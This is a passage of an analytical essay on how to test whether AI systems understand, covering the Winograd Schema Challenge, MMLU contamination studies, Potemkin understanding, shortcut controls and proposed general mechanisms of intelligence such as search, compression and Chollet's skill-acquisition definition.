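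The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in 2016, and the winning program scored 58% in the first round. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz explain in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that this round consisted of 60 ambiguous pronouns, most of them from published writing, because these are easier to collect than the matched pairs in Winograd schemas. The schemas were reserved for a second round, but nobody qualified for it. No program scored above about 48% until the organisers corrected the punctuation in the input files. Some questions had more than two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 45%, according to a contestant's blog post, *Winograd Schema Challenge 2016 results* (2019). When the organisers tested their material on 21 people, 91% of the answers matched the intended ones, according to *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge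 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016).

Three years later the test was no longer difficult. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) records scores of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November on a standard collection of 273 sentences. Both scores came from language models trained first on large amounts of text and then on similar pronoun problems. Vid Kocijan produced the first score as a graduate student. The researcher Ed Hovy had warned in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably find a way to solve the challenge.

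Some of the sentences contained a shortcut despite the designers' care. In one, a tree fell and crashed through the roof of a house, and the text continues "Now, I have to get it repaired." People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can choose "roof" without working out what happened. In 2018 a group led by Paul Trichelair asked people to mark such sentences, and they found 37 of the 273 (13.6%). An automated measure later picked out largely the same ones.

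This shortcut explains little of the later success. A score of 90.1% is 246 correct answers out of 273. Even if those included all 37 easy sentences, the model got 209 of the other 236 right, or nearly 89%. Elazar and colleagues, whom Kocijan and colleagues cite, offered broader explanations: lenient scoring, other leftover clues, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training text. When they corrected for these, the scores of models at the time fell significantly.

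### What the defeat showed

In an email to Davis in February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that clever engineers would solve this one narrow kind of problem without solving the problem of understanding language. Kocijan's co-authors include two of the test's designers, and they accept that Hofstadter was right. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to use it too. They also point out that the sentences cover only a small part of common sense. Just one schema, for example, concerns what people know about each other's beliefs.

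The defeat shows that a high score is weak evidence of general common sense, but it doesn't show what the models did instead. Kocijan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on pronoun problems might apply the fact that small things fit into large ones only when resolving pronouns. That would be narrow knowledge rather than a cue like the movement of a questioner's head. Their examples of language models giving nonsensical answers date from 2022 or earlier, so we can infer little from them about what current models can do.

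In 2013 Charles Ortiz suggested requiring programs to explain their choices. The designers left this out of the Winograd schema test because nobody had a clear way to mark explanations. They now see a conflict between tests that are easy to mark, such as the Winograd schemas, and tests that settle whether a program is intelligent.

### Questions a model may already have seen

The schemas had been on the web for years before models began to solve them. Researchers call a test contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. A model can pass a contaminated test by recalling memorised answers instead of working them out.

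*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.

In their first experiment, which did not involve the models, they took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for the opening words of each. They flagged a question if the search results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the right answer. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. The most striking figure, 66.7% for philosophy, is six questions out of nine. They also estimate that contamination adds about four percentage points to a typical score, but they calculated this by multiplying the accuracy by the contamination rate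 and by 0.4. They did not compare the models' results on flagged and unflagged questions.

A question can be on the web without a model having memorised it, so the second experiment changed the wording. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions in two ways. One version was a paraphrase, and the other described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. If a model relies on familiar wording, its accuracy should fall:

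| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

Average accuracy fell by 7.0 points from the original to the indirect version. The drops for Llama and Qwen are large enough to take seriously, but the experiment has several weaknesses. Reddy and Karmakar's results by subject and by model should have the same average, but accuracy on the original questions averages 66.0% by subject and 61.5% by model. Using the 66.0% figure would make the drop 11.5 points. GPT-4o did better on the paraphrases it wrote than on the original questions. Indirect questions can also be harder for anyone, because the reader first has to work out who or what they describe. No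 people took the rewritten questions, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from this added difficulty.

In the third experiment, Reddy and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or a word from the question and asked the models to restore it. They flagged a question if the model restored the hidden word exactly or produced at least half of the words in the hidden option. On average this flagged 72.5% of questions, but that figure probably exaggerates what the models had memorised. A fluent reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and the wrong options in an exam question tend to resemble each other. The models reproduced a wrong option word for word in 14.2% of cases, which is better evidence of memory, although some short options would be easy to guess too.

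DeepSeek-R1's results were odd. It scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and it never restored a missing word or option exactly, though it partly matched three quarters of the options. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it had stored the meaning of the questions but not their wording. A fault in how they collected its answers seems at least as likely, because even a model with no memory of the questions should have guessed some of the missing words, and the other models restored about half of them or more. If the experimenters had graded a long stretch of the model's reasoning as its answer, that text would have matched many options partly and none exactly.

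These models had probably memorised part of a well-known public test, and some were sensitive to its wording. The experiments do not show how much of their scores depended on this.

### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A model can also fail to do things we would expect of any person who gave the same answers. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when it was asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. It then correctly said that the word did not rhyme. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages of painted fronts with no houses behind them.

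Their definition starts with the set X of all strings of text relevant to a concept. For the concept of a haiku, X contains possible definitions of a haiku and possible examples. An interpretation f assigns 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to the others, and f\* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get examples wrong in a predictable manner. A small set of questions S can therefore be enough to test a person. Mancoridis and colleagues call S a keystone if it has this property, and no smaller set would do:

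If f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A language model has Potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers all the keystone questions about the concept correctly but still misunderstands it. Keystone questions are chosen so that a person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. Exams designed for people are unreliable for models because models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

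"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. The study covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models had to define each concept, identify instances of it, produce an instance that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an instance or stopped being one. To keep out memorised material, some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training ended.

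The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing. A model that guessed would get half the classifications wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. The 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. Failure rates for producing examples ranged from 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.62 for Qwen2-VL.

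*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this doubling inflates the numbers. However, the post halves all three rates, while Mancoridis and colleagues say that they rescaled only the classification results. Its more serious objection is that students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people, and the study has no human comparison group to show how often this happens. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this. When they required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, the models did only slightly better on further questions. They also print failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Those examples are persuasive individually, but they do not show how large the gap between defining and applying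 a concept would be for people on the same tasks. The critic accepts that the results are some evidence of poor generalisation, and doubts that people would fail as often.

In a separate check that needed no human marking, the experimenters asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model to classify what it had written. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before it answers.

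Mancoridis and colleagues then had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and mark the answers. The marks differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, which the researchers describe as a lower bound on misunderstanding. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not accept its own answer. But the procedure also told models to write slightly wrong answers on purpose. If a model wrote a correct answer by mistake and then marked it correct, that would count against its understanding too. This might help explain why o3-mini, which rarely contradicted itself in the simpler check, did worse than average here.

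None of the models in these experiments is current. Later work suggests that the gap between stating and using knowledge is real but uneven. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise what people in a story think with how well they apply that knowledge. The gap was pronounced on one set of stories and under nine percentage points on another. On a third set, a Qwen model did better at applying the knowledge than at recognising it. Further training and changes to the prompt recovered part of the loss, so some of the failures were not due to missing knowledge. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Potemkin understanding alongside the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent.

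### Controls that catch tricks

Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, argues that AI researchers should test models as psychologists test babies and animals, who cannot reliably explain themselves either. Most studies report only how many answers were right. She wants researchers to look for other ways a model could produce the same answers, and to design experiments that would detect them.

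The simplest control is to test a program on new questions. Most of the programs in the 2016 pronoun contest contained only the knowledge needed for examples that the organisers had already published, and they did no better than chance on new ones. But the new questions must not allow the same shortcuts as the old ones. Researchers often divide one collection at random into training and test questions, and Kocijan and colleagues warn that a shortcut that runs through the whole collection will then work on both parts.

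A better control uses puzzles on which the trick and the ability give different answers. Mitchell and Martha Lewis used puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" The usual answer is pqrt. They then specified an alphabet with some letters in a different order. If u came straight after s, for example, the right answer would be pqru, but a model that relied on the ordinary alphabet would still answer pqrt. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models in the study, all of which are now old, did substantially worse.

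A test on newer models applies the same idea to physics. In worlds with different physical laws, a model that recites the familiar ones should make recognisable errors. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. The researchers looked for predictions with the right direction but a ratio carried over from the familiar laws, and found none among 45. This is evidence against one form of recitation, but five trials per model are too few to rank the models, and newer versions have since replaced them.

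Researchers can also ask how a system reached its answer, as Ortiz had suggested for the Winograd schemas. Mitchell's group gave people and models puzzles based on ARC, a test of inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models, which included OpenAI's o3. The models received the colours as code numbers, and in one puzzle Gemini based its rule on the size of the numbers, which was irrelevant to the pattern. Scoring only the grids would not have revealed this difference. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but in this study the stated rules nearly always matched the models' grids.

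Repeating a question, or looking at which questions a system gets wrong, can reveal more about its method. Mitchell describes work showing that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was unlikely text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models trained to reason do much better on such tasks, but their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is. A method that applied the same rule to every input would not show this pattern.

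Failing a control is no more conclusive than passing one. Mitchell points out that a system may have an ability but be unable to show it, just as a baby may know that a hidden toy still exists but lack the coordination to reach it. When her group gave models pictures of the grids instead of numbers, the models sometimes stated the right rule but got the size of the grid wrong. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who find a task that people can do and models cannot, and conclude that the models lack the ability altogether. That conclusion follows only if an ability is either fully present or fully absent. Pfungst guarded against a similar mistake by leaving the blinders on Hans in both conditions. Researchers who reword an exam question likewise need to check that the new wording is no harder for people.

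### Tricks nobody has thought of

Researchers usually have to suspect a particular trick before they can design a control for it. In 2007 psychologists reported that babies as young as six months preferred a puppet that helped another one up a hill to a puppet that pushed it down. They had run sound controls for several simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement. Five years later, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill after it had been helped, which none of those controls dealt with. When they moved the bouncing to the scene with the unhelpful puppet, the babies preferred that puppet instead. The first team disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a repeat of the experiment across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

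Stumpf's group checked for the aids that animal trainers were known to use, and the designers of the Winograd schemas ruled out word order and simple associations. In both cases the system passed every control, but this excluded only the explanations the experimenters had considered.

Some controls exclude more explanations than others. When Pfungst made sure that nobody present knew the answer, he did not yet know what cue Hans was using. The test would have worked equally well for a sound, a smell or the "thought-waves" that one newspaper correspondent proposed, because nobody present had an answer to convey. Similarly, a question that nobody had answered before a model's training ended excludes a memorised answer in any wording, though the model could still be using a rule of thumb that happens to fit the question.

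The rule for even numbers that omits zero could pass a very long series of such tests, as long as none of the numbers ended in zero. It would answer new numbers correctly, give the same answer every time and handle any rewording. Thirty numbers drawn at random would expose it about 96% of the time, but testers have no comparable way to sample everything an intelligent system might have to deal with. They can add further controls as they think of them, or examine the mechanism itself.

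## What general mechanisms have been proposed for intelligence?

Examining a mechanism helps only if we know what a general one would look like. René Descartes addressed this in his 1637 *Discourse on the Method* (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), when he asked how to tell a person from a machine built to look and act like one. He thought such a machine could never arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". It might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding. He called reason "a universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each one.

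Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could converse, but only impossible "for all practical purposes" for one to have enough parts to cope with everything in life. The second, more cautious claim has held up better. Block's table of conversations, which has a separate entry for each case, would be too large to fit in the observable universe. But Descartes was wrong to assume that a machine needs a separate part for each case. The rules in Levesque's pamphlet on addition, for example, work for any list of numbers.

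Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, applies this point to the rulebook in Searle's Chinese Room. Someone could ask about infinitely many sums in Chinese, and a finite book can't list them all, so a book that covers every one must contain a general method. The proof is sound, but it requires the room to answer every sum, and a Turing test doesn't. No Chinese speaker can multiply two million-digit numbers, so a room that imitates a speaker may reply that the question is too hard. Choi extends the argument to history, geography and other open-ended topics, where "I don't know" is an even more natural reply.

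The requirement, then, is one finite mechanism that copes with an open range of cases. Researchers disagree about what such a mechanism would do.

### Searching through symbols

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, proposed symbol manipulation as a general mechanism for intelligence in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a symbol as a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a state of a computer's memory, that can stand for something and combine with other symbols into expressions. A physical symbol system contains such expressions and the processes that create, copy and change them. Newell and Simon held that any system capable of general intelligent action will turn out to be a symbol system, and that any sufficiently large symbol system could be organised to act intelligently.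 They presented this as an empirical hypothesis that evidence could overturn, and compared it to the biological doctrine that living things consist of cells.

Newell and Simon also proposed that symbol systems solve problems by search. The system receives a starting point, a set of permitted moves and a test for success. It applies the moves to generate new expressions, checks them, and returns one that passes. Suppose the task is to get from 3 to 14 by doubling or adding 1. Of the eight possible sequences of three moves, only one (double, add 1, double) reaches 14. A problem with ten choices at each of twenty steps has 10^20 possible sequences.

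Newell and Simon thought that the main task of intelligence was to avoid this explosion, and that people and programs do so with heuristics. In the example, a system could work backwards from 14, halving even numbers and subtracting 1 from odd ones, to reach 7, 6 and then 3. If the target were 8, the same heuristic would lead to 4 and then 2, and the system would miss the solution of adding 1 to 3 and doubling the result.

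An intelligent system that worked without symbols would refute the hypothesis's claim that symbols are necessary for intelligence. Neural networks look like an example, since their builders supply adjustable numbers instead of symbols. Defenders can reply that a trained network may use those numbers to represent symbols. But if they count any orderly internal activity as symbols, no observation could refute the claim. The claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence is also hard to refute, because a program that fails may just be badly organised.

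ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle sets that began with the coloured grids of ARC, provides some evidence about search. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes how the top programs in a 2020 contest tried chains of operations from a hand-written library until one fitted the examples. When the designers made ARC-AGI-2, they removed or redesigned puzzles that were too vulnerable to this approach.

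Programs that combined neural networks with symbolic methods also had limited success on the original puzzles, according to *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), which argues for deep learning (training networks with many layers). One program solved 14.8% of the evaluation puzzles and another solved 18 out of 400. The suggested reasons are that symbolic methods perceive the grids poorly and that some rules are hard to express in code. Both reasons suggest a problem with the vocabulary the programmers chose more than with search, since a search can find only what its vocabulary can express.

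### Finding a short description

Another tradition treats intelligence, or a large part of it, as compression. Its best-known principle is minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Given some data D, it favours the hypothesis H with the smallest value of

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data for someone who already knows the hypothesis.

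The three ways of telling odd numbers from even ones provide an example. Suppose the data are the correct labels for the numbers 1 to 1,000, at one bit each. Suppose also that the rule that omits zero takes 40 bits to state and the correct rule takes 50. The flawed rule mislabels 100 of the numbers, and specifying which 100 takes about 464 bits.

| Method | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the labels | Total |
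|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rule that forgets zero | 40 | about 464 | about 504 |
| Correct rule | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The exceptions to the flawed rule all end in zero. Stating this pattern takes about ten bits instead of 464 and gives the correct rule. For the numbers 1 to 9 alone, however, the stored list takes 9 bits, fewer than either rule. The correct rule saves space only when there are more than 50 labels, so under this principle it is better to memorise when data are scarce and generalise when they are plentiful.

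One proposed mechanism for intelligence is compression, which is closely related to prediction. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome with predicted probability p, so an outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a language model to assign higher probabilities to the words that come next therefore also shortens the code for the text. A system based on compression looks for a short description of its observations and uses that description to predict what comes next. If better compression did not lead to better predictions and better solutions to problems, that would count against the proposal.

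Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tested whether compression alone can produce intelligent behaviour. Their program, CompressARC, starts with a neural network that has random settings and has not been trained on any other puzzle. It adjusts the settings so that the network can reproduce a single puzzle from as few bits as possible, and the network fills in the missing grid in the process. CompressARC solved 34.75% of the training puzzles in the first ARC-AGI set and 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. Liao and Gu present this as evidence that compression is sufficient to produce intelligent behaviour. It evidently produces some, although CompressARC failed on most of the evaluation puzzles.

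### Why compression may not be enough

To act intelligently, a system must both compress data into a shorter description and use that description to work out which action would achieve a goal. A file-compression program does only the first, so it can make a book's file smaller but can't answer a question about the plot.

A system that relies on compression also needs a way to find short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x. Mathematicians have proved that no program can calculate it for every string. A real system therefore has to search a limited set of descriptions, and if it searches poorly it will achieve little, even if it is based on a good principle. CompressARC searches only the settings of one neural network, which it can improve in small steps.

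Even the shortest description may be wrong. If a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, "always heads" describes the tosses compactly but doesn't help predict the next one. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructs, as computer programs, the rules that people seem to infer from ARC puzzles, and finds that these are often simpler than the intended rules. In one puzzle, the solver has to find which of eight rotations and reflections of a pattern matches some scattered coloured cells. A program that always applies the same one is fourteen lines shorter, but it leaves out how to choose between them. Minimum description length penalises a program for each example it gets wrong, but with only a few examples, the total penalty can be smaller than the reduction in program length.

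In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that understanding requires more than compression. Following Dennett, Freeborn counts a pattern in data as real only if a finite description of it both compresses the data and predicts them much more reliably than chance. To understand something, an agent must contain a model of such patterns, and stable rules must connect the model to the thing it represents. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree and places a system that has only memorised its training data at the bottom of the scale.

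### Acquiring new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to judging a system by its skill at particular tasks, because developers can produce that skill with training data or build it in. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for its initial knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new tasks. If two chess programs started with the same built-in knowledge of the game and reached the same standard, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent.

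A learner of this kind uses a few examples of an unfamiliar task, together with what it already knows, to work out how to do the task. Block's table would not qualify, because it never acquires a skill. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI contests, likewise holds that brute-force search demonstrates skill but not intelligence.

Chollet's definition seems to imply that a system that has finished learning is not intelligent, yet a doctor who lost the ability to form lasting memories could still make intelligent diagnoses. Chollet could answer that working out an unusual case in ten minutes is a small act of skill acquisition, even if the doctor forgets it the next day. Measuring intelligence this way is also difficult in practice, because nobody can say how much of a language model's training text should count as experience of a given task.

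Chollet's definition specifies what a learner must achieve but not how. If systems that learned new puzzles from few examples were no better than other systems at learning anything else, we would have reason to doubt that the definition captures general intelligence.

### Learning on a large scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, was less concerned with efficiency. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from 2019, he wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own knowledge into programs, but general methods that made better use of growing computing power eventually outperformed them. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows. He thought the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers should build in only the means of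 discovering them.

Learning uses experience and computing power to automatically adjust a system so that its results improve. Sutton's view of learning would be wrong if extra computing power stopped helping while hand-built knowledge kept its advantage. Models trained on large amounts of text have succeeded at the Winograd schemas, which supports his view.

The dispute about tricks concerns what training produces, so even if Sutton is right about how to train intelligent machines, someone still has to find out which kind of mechanism a particular machine has learned.

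### Creating explanations

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that accounts of intelligence based on learning from data leave out the creation of new explanations. According to an editor's introduction to his *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in seeing scientific theories as "bold conjectures" that people test against the evidence but do not derive from it. On this view, the mind starts with a problem, guesses at explanations, criticises them and keeps whichever survives. Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, an idea close to Descartes's universal instrument.

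In *Creative Blocks* (2012), Deutsch recalls that he had seen calendar years beginning with 19 thousands of times, yet was not surprised when they changed to 20. He uses this against the idea that we form theories by assuming the future will resemble the past. The example refutes crude extrapolation, but someone who favours compression can easily reply that "add one each year" is a short description of the same calendars and predicts the change.

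Deutsch has a stronger argument about specifying creativity. If programmers could list the explanations of dark matter that a program should produce, they would already have created those explanations. Mathematics partly answers this argument, because we can recognise a correct proof without having thought of it first. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Levent Alpöge recently proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. Scientific explanations have no equally decisive test, although observations can eliminate many of them. The Riemann hypothesis was also an exact question that people had already posed, while Deutsch's universal explainer would have to come up with new ideas without being given such a question. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is now preparing tasks to test for this ability.

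Programs can already conjecture and criticise in a limited setting. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for games with unexplained rules. A harness is the software around a model that gives it a task and carries out its actions. The model writes its guess about the rules as a program, compares the program's predictions with what has happened in the game, and revises the program. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% in an ordinary test.

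Deutsch could accept this and say that the rules of a game are far simpler than a new scientific theory. A machine that arrived at deep new theories just by extending regularities in its data would be evidence against his view. But he does not say how a mind makes its conjectures, so he describes an ability more than a mechanism. Others could claim that search or compression produces that ability.

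### Measuring how general a system is

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to cover every possible kind of task with one formula. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could produce. Simple environments therefore count for more than complex ones. With only three environments, the calculation might look like this:

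| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.25 | 0.325 |

The generalist scores higher here, but if its reward were 0.6 in each environment, its total would be 0.244, slightly below the specialist's. Perfect performance in one simple environment can outweigh fair performance in all three. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. If a different language made environment C ten bits longer to describe relative to the others, C's relative weight would fall by a factor of 1,024. Researchers can only approximate the full sum because no program can calculate K in general.

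Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on the rewards an agent obtains, so it is a behavioural measure and Block's objection applies to it. Two agents that earned the same rewards would get the same score, even if one looked up its actions in a table.

Choi proposes a measure that does depend on the mechanism. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce, where independent means that knowing one output does not help to predict another. C(S) is the length in bits of a complete description of the system. Choi says that a system knows a domain if its density grows without limit as the problems get larger, which happens when N keeps growing and C stays fixed. Multiplication provides a worked case, with figures that follow Choi's assumptions about storage:

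| System | C in bits | log₂ N | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table for one-digit numbers | 700 | 6.6 | 0.0095 |
| Table for two-digit numbers | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.00019 |
| Algorithm, on one-digit numbers | 800 | 6.6 | 0.0083 |
| Algorithm, on two-digit numbers | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Algorithm, on 100-digit numbers | 800 | 664 | 0.83 |

Choi prints 0.00005 for the larger table, but the formula gives 0.00019. On one-digit numbers, the small table has a higher density than the algorithm, because the algorithm contains the same table plus some rules. As the numbers get longer, the algorithm's density becomes higher than the table's. Choi therefore judges systems by how their density changes rather than by its value at any one size.

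An electronic adder built for numbers of a fixed length needs about twice as many parts to handle numbers twice as long, so its density stays roughly constant. Choi therefore concludes that the circuit computes sums without knowing addition, even though it gives the same answers as the algorithm for every number it can take. Like Block, Choi allows two systems with the same outputs to differ in intelligence, but Choi bases the difference on a quantity we can calculate.

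However, the formula is not enough on its own, because it counts different outputs without checking whether they are any good. A program that prints back whatever the user types has a tiny description and unlimited independent outputs, so its density grows faster than that of the multiplication algorithm. ELIZA comes close to this when it returns the user's sentence with the pronouns swapped. To address this problem, Choi restricts the main claims to domains in which we can specify the correct output. An echoing program would then count as knowing how to copy, but nothing else. This restriction works for arithmetic, but nobody has specified the correct reply to a conversational remark, such as one about somebody's father.

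Choi also classifies people and language models as knowing many domains, because a brain or a model has a fixed size while the number of things it can produce keeps growing. But we would first have to show that the outputs stay correct as the problems get larger, which is the point in dispute. For example, a model that multiplied three-digit numbers correctly but guessed at longer ones could produce unlimited wrong answers.

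### A program built from three of the ideas

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) describe AlexNot, a program they built to see how far a purely symbolic system could get on ARC-AGI-2. It combines search, compression and pattern matching, without any neural network. AlexNot receives the example grids from one puzzle, and its pattern matchers look for features that nearly everyone recognises, such as movement or number, to guide it towards promising operations. An evolutionary search varies the candidate programs and favours those that best compress the examples, meaning short programs that make few errors. AlexNot ends with a range of possible answers, weighted by how well the programs that produced them performed, and people can read every step of its reasoning.

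AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. According to ARC Prize, the top three entries in the 2025 contest scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at about $0.20 per puzzle. Case and Danger point out that this makes AlexNot more than 5,000 times cheaper. The scores are harder to compare than the costs, because the contest used private puzzles, while AlexNot was tested on public ones that its programmers could study.

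AlexNot is fast enough to run alongside another solver within the contest's time limit. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had earlier scored 24.0%, which suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses, but the difference is an exact measure of the gain only if both scores come from the same puzzles.

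Other systems have since scored much higher. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 contest reached 91.25%. AlexNot is still useful evidence that compression, search and pattern matching can together solve some unfamiliar problems at very little cost. But a low running cost is different from efficiency in Chollet's sense, because AlexNot's programmers built knowledge into its pattern matchers.

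Case and Danger also adapted the program to find differential equations, which describe how quantities change, from short and noisy series of measurements. It rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. Success on such a different kind of problem is better evidence of a general mechanism than a few more points on ARC-AGI-2 would be. The more of the program the two kinds of problem can share, the stronger that evidence is. Case and Danger call AlexNot a proof of concept and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

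### Many methods and no single mechanism

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought it was a mistake to look for a single principle behind intelligence. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large society of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. He wrote that "there is no trick" that makes us intelligent, and that our power comes from the diversity of our methods. Some processes work on a problem, while others notice when the first ones get stuck and switch to another approach. Minsky thus welcomed the possibility that Levesque rejected, that intelligence is a collection of methods that each look unimpressive on examination. *general intelligence is not that definite* makes the related argument that we shouldn't hope to understand human intelligence completely, because even one mind is already a very rich thing.

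One of the best ARC solvers combines many parts, but that doesn't settle whether its reasoning depends on many mechanisms, as Minsky's view would suggest, or on one. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes the system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, and credits the result to many complementary choices. Independent agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another component inspects and revises their answers. But the same language model runs all the agents, and several of the other choices, such as storing the model's numbers in three bits each, were ways to fit a large model onto limited hardware.

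Disabling parts of a system would be a better test of whether its intelligence comes from a single general mechanism or many specialised methods. Damaging a general mechanism should impair every kind of task, while removing a specialised method should impair only the tasks that use it. Experimenters would have to allow for shared parts, such as memory, because damaging those would impair many tasks in either case.

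New kinds of task provide another test. A single general mechanism should handle them without additions. If Minsky is right, a system will often need a new method, and its description will get longer as it handles more kinds of task. The two views are harder to tell apart when a system can handle a new task by combining old methods, and a few dozen methods can combine in an enormous number of ways. A large enough collection of methods, with good ways to choose between them, might cover an open-ended range of cases and so meet Descartes's requirement.

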